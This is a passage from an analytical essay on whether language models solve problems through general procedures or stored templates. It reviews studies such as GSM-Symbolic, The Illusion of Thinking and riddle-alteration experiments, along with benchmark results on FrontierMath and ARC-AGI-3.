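The researcher who proposed the heuristics hypothesis objected that separate letter-shifting rules would produce the same fall in accuracy if the network had only a limited ability to chain them. The objection is sound, but a chain of such rules would itself be a decoding procedure that applies templates repeatedly. The remaining question is whether the network has a separate rule for each letter or a single rule with a slot for any letter.

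Patching and ablation could help show whether an open model shifts letters using separate rules or one general rule. If the rules are separate, disabling the one that turns D into C should harm only decodings that pass through that step. Moving G back five places to B would fail, but moving Z back five places to U would still work. If there is one general rule, disabling it should affect the whole alphabet.

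### General procedures made of small parts

Any procedure breaks down into simple rules, so finding a small template inside a model is weak evidence that the model lacks a general procedure. Better evidence comes from how many rules the model has for the cases it covers, whether those rules share intermediate results, and whether they still work outside the training data.

By this standard, Llama 3 8B's method for addition falls between a look-up table and the column addition taught in school. About 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers, including zero, sum to 1,000 or less. The model adds such pairs using about 3,200 important neurons and some other parts, which is far more compact than storing every sum separately. But column addition needs only 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

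Researchers can also mistake their own concepts for the model's. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules that people would recognise, and acknowledge that this may have biased their findings. Some of the neurons they could not classify may follow a rule that nobody has thought to look for.

Interventions work best when a proposed mechanism is precise enough to predict a particular wrong answer, as with "ixe". Such precision is feasible for a task with two possible patterns. An inference like Mendel's would involve many more steps, and a model would probably write most of them down. Researchers could also alter the written steps, for instance by changing a ratio from 3:1 to 2:1, and see whether the model's theory changed to match. If it didn't, the model might have been recalling Mendel's answer, much as GPT-4 sometimes reached the right word after decoding the letters wrongly.

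## How models and people do on unfamiliar problems

Researchers can test both people and models on unfamiliar problems, even though they can't ablate parts of a person's brain at will and outsiders can't look inside the strongest commercial models. A system that retrieves stored cases should do much worse on problems unlike those it has stored, while a system with a general procedure should do about as well on unfamiliar problems as on equally hard familiar ones.

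It is hard to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar. Developers rarely publish their training data, and nobody has a record of every puzzle a person has seen. A problem can also have a familiar structure despite new wording, like a question about chickens and rabbits rewritten to be about ducks and goats. Once a test becomes well known, developers can train models on similar problems, as may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles.

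One way around this is to alter a familiar problem so that the stored answer becomes wrong. Mistakes are then informative, because a system that retrieves answers will tend to give the old one. Researchers have also used puzzles they can make as long as they like, games they keep secret, and unsolved mathematical problems.

### Changing the numbers in school problems

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths questions, and many models' training data probably includes copies of it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots, and filled each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question and having them write out their reasoning. In other versions, they added conditions to the question or a remark that didn't affect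 the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

A model with a general method for solving a question should do equally well whatever names and numbers fill the slots. Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

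The drop is weak evidence. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the statistical test treated each model's original score as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. A model that can answer 80% of such questions will often score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions. They also emphasized that Gemma's scores differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of new questions, but a model with the same 79% chance of answering every question correctly would vary by even more over 50 sets.

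The errors that models make when a question includes an irrelevant remark are harder to dismiss. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question gave today's prices for some school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the bill.

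These mistakes look like templates applied in the wrong place. In most school problems every number matters, and "but five of them" usually means that five should be subtracted. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the stray remark generally helped little, though some of the weaker models improved a good deal.

Even in this study, the newest model was much less prone to the error than the older ones. It also did about as well with two extra conditions as with none, so the steep decline in the smaller models does not hold for all language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with an imagined schoolchild who really understands the maths, but they did not report how real schoolchildren handle the problem about the five small kiwis.

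### Making puzzles longer

Some of the same researchers then tested models that reason at length before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The other three puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river with limits on who may be left with whom.

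The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not reason at length. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while long reasoning helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As puzzles approached the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

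Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the results do not support claims about fundamental limits. It argues that models have some awareness of how much they can write, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that a long solution is not necessarily a hard one. According to its acknowledgements, the language model Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

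Some of the puzzles were impossible, but that explains only part of the failure. If the boat holds three, six or more pairs of people cannot cross, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The limit on length also matters only for the largest puzzles. At five tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi would exceed 64,000 tokens at 14 disks, but Claude's accuracy was near zero from 8 disks on.

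Occasional slips don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that solves the 5-disk puzzle 95% of the time would still solve the 8-disk puzzle about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. So the error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew. Claude typically made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. A model that responded to a long list by writing down moves without working them out would produce this pattern, and would also write less. That would be a failure to finish the task, but would not show that the model lacked the method.

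When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. This is a problem for the view that repeated template application is enough, because the proofs behind that view assume reliable steps. But a short program can print all the moves for any number of disks, and an agent could leave the repetition to it, much as in the proof that agents are Turing-complete.

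The contrast between puzzles is more relevant to whether models rely on stored templates. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rare on the web, so we would expect this gap if success depends on familiarity. But the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule that gives the next move every time, whereas the river puzzle requires looking ahead and sometimes bringing people back. People might find the river puzzle harder for the same reason, but the study had no human participants.

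### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and people on the same altered problems. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, there are 10 peaches, someone takes away 7, and you now have 7. The solution is that you took them. In the altered version, someone takes away 3, and you have 7 because 10 − 3 is 7.

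Nine models answered each question ten times, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six questions on paper, with no time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting any answer that made logical sense as correct.

| Who answered | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
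| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

Models and people made opposite kinds of mistakes. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 91% came from looking for a trick, while 58% of people's wrong answers to genuine riddles came from taking them too literally.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of retrieval, because skill at riddles would not explain why remembering the original made models worse at the altered version, which is easier.

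Appearance alone doesn't explain the models' answers, though. Their share of inventive answers fell from 83% on the genuine riddles to 50% on the altered ones, which lacked the trick. People's share fell more, from 63% to 12%.

A model that remembered a riddle did not necessarily misapply it either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles, but Claude got about a third of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86%. Gemini's advantage over the other models is therefore not due to remembering fewer riddles. Gemini also did better than people on both kinds of question.

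None of the models used extended reasoning, so the study tested something close to their first reaction, while people had as long as they liked. The researchers also left out eight answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite. A fairer test would let the models reason first and include people who know the originals by heart. Such people might do worse than the Princeton group. Psychologists have known since 1981 that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.

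### Soup, stoves and paintings

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found much more similarity between people and models. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 46 language models and 142 people recruited online. In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't change where Ali is. In another, a painting is north of Ali, and the answer is the same. But people got 64% of such questions right when the questions were about distant places and only 58% when they were about nearby things.

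People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, got 61% right. Across the 22 combinations of 11 topics and two formats, Gemma's results correlated with people's at 0.89. The match on individual questions was weaker but still clear, and it remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were. The stronger models resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%.

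Some small changes to a problem had large effects on the answers. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both people and models often still choose "warmer". When Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the food, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said that stew would.

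People in a second group saw a question again later in the session if they had got it wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes and defend them in writing, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

But consistent answers may reflect a different reading of the question. Few adults can believe that a stove heats a stew on a table across the room. Participants probably assumed that the stove was mentioned for a reason, as people normally do in conversation, and so connected it with the stew. The models that subtracted the small kiwis may likewise have treated the kiwis' size as relevant because it was mentioned. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely of two answers. This reading doesn't undermine all of their case, because people connected the stove with stew, which usually belongs on one, much more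 often than with coffee.

The researchers then tested which attention heads in the models affected this match. For each question, they made three changes that reversed the right answer, such as "north" to "south", and three that should not affect it, such as "painting" to "mountain". They patched one head at a time to find which heads responded more to the relation and which responded more to the incidental details. In Gemma, disabling the heads that responded more to details reduced the match with people's answers more than disabling random heads did, while disabling those that responded more to the relation reduced it less. Results pooled across 15 models were similar.

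Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns. The experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. If people's accuracy depends on incidental details, only the parts of a model that respond to those details can reproduce the effect, so removing those parts was almost certain to reduce the match. A head that carries the word "painting" may also help apply a general rule. In the experiments on ABA patterns, some heads carried particular tokens, but the model used those tokens to fill a slot. The experiment also can't show that people produce the same errors by the same mechanism, because only the models had parts disabled.

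Models and people can get similar scores while making different errors. In the psychologist Peter Wason's reasoning task, people see four cards and a rule, such as "anyone drinking beer must be an adult", and choose which cards to turn over to check it. The correct choices here are "beer" and "child", but many people choose wrongly when the rule is about arbitrary letters and numbers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that models also did better with realistic rules. However, the models chose a card to which the rule did not apply, such as "lemonade", more often than people did, while people made other mistakes more often.

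### What counts as content

Fascendini and colleagues say that people reason from a problem's content and models from its appearance. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people and models both match patterns, citing as evidence that both are sensitive to content. The two studies define content differently. Fascendini and colleagues, who used riddles, mean details that determine the answer, such as the number of peaches taken away, while Studdiford and Lupyan, who used everyday situations, mean details that should make no difference, such as whether Ali is standing near a painting or a city. A good reasoner would respond to the first kind of detail and ignore the second, and neither study found that people or most models did this reliably.

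There is also disagreement about people. Incidental details led people and models to the same mistakes about stoves, while the form of a riddle led them to opposite mistakes. What people and models have stored could explain both results. Models have read the riddles many times, but most of the people had not seen them before. Both have plenty of experience with soup, directly or through text. If people who know the riddles also give the old answers to the altered versions, that would support Studdiford and Lupyan. If they notice the change as easily as everyone else, people have a way of checking a retrieved answer against the question that most of the nine models lacked, at least without extended reasoning.

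### Forecasts from March 2025

Ruthenis thought that models apply stored templates, so he predicted in *A Bear Case* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, would make models reliable in fixed environments and useless outside them. He did not expect it to help much in fields where answers are hard to check. He also wrote that game-playing models got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, and he predicted that future models would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps".

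He was less sure about mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, by the end of 2025, but thought it might take years. He did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics in general. He wrote that if they did, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid.

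FrontierMath's hardest tier appeared four months after Ruthenis's post, when the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Ruthenis had not considered FrontierMath very difficult, so this result does little to refute him. The problems also had known answers, and the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores on the earlier version may be unreliable.

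Open problems are a better test of novelty, because if nobody has found a solution, none can have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI used such problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Even then, novelty is not certain, because several problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a popular website listed as open already had solutions in older papers.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many include computer-checkable proofs, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest. Although mathematics is not solved, and mathematicians will need time to judge how much of this work contains new ideas, a model that produces so many original proofs comes close to the case that Ruthenis set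 aside. By his own account, his other predictions then need a fresh argument.

### Games that nobody has played before

ARC-AGI-3 tests induction more directly, using unfamiliar games. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the program that runs every model the same way, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

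ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. It published both scores on the same day for the same model, and they differ by 37 percentage points. A good record of what had happened so far evidently made a large difference, whether Astra was applying templates or doing something else.

This is strong evidence against Ruthenis's description of models as getting stuck in loops, and against any view that templates stop working just beyond the training data. It does not settle his point about fields where answers are hard to check, since games and proofs both have clear criteria for success.

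Research is closer to that kind of field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the study came before GPT-6 Astra. Still, as Ruthenis predicted, the agents could carry out the work but did not produce what the researchers would accept as a good answer to an open question.

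### What a high score rules out

The model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games, which rules out a low limit on how well it can do on them. The score is equally compatible with two explanations: templates generalize much further than critics in 2024 and 2025 expected, or the model has some other way of handling new problems.

A template system could play such games by applying general patterns that aren't specific to any one game. It might try each control once and record what changed, assume that the same action will have the same effect next time, and treat anything that runs down with each move as a limit. Whether its success would count for or against the template account depends on whether "template" includes patterns this general or only stored cases.

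Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, interpreting the score also depends on knowing how much practice the model had, which OpenAI's customers can't see. If developers had trained Astra on many games they made themselves, its score would reflect the size of its store of templates more than its ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

Failures are also ambiguous. The models that subtracted small kiwis seem to have misapplied a template, but a different template would have given the right answer, and o1-preview used it more often than its predecessors. Such an error shows that a system used the wrong template, but not that no template would have worked. People's answers about stew on the table are ambiguous in the same way, and we don't usually conclude from them that people cannot do physics.
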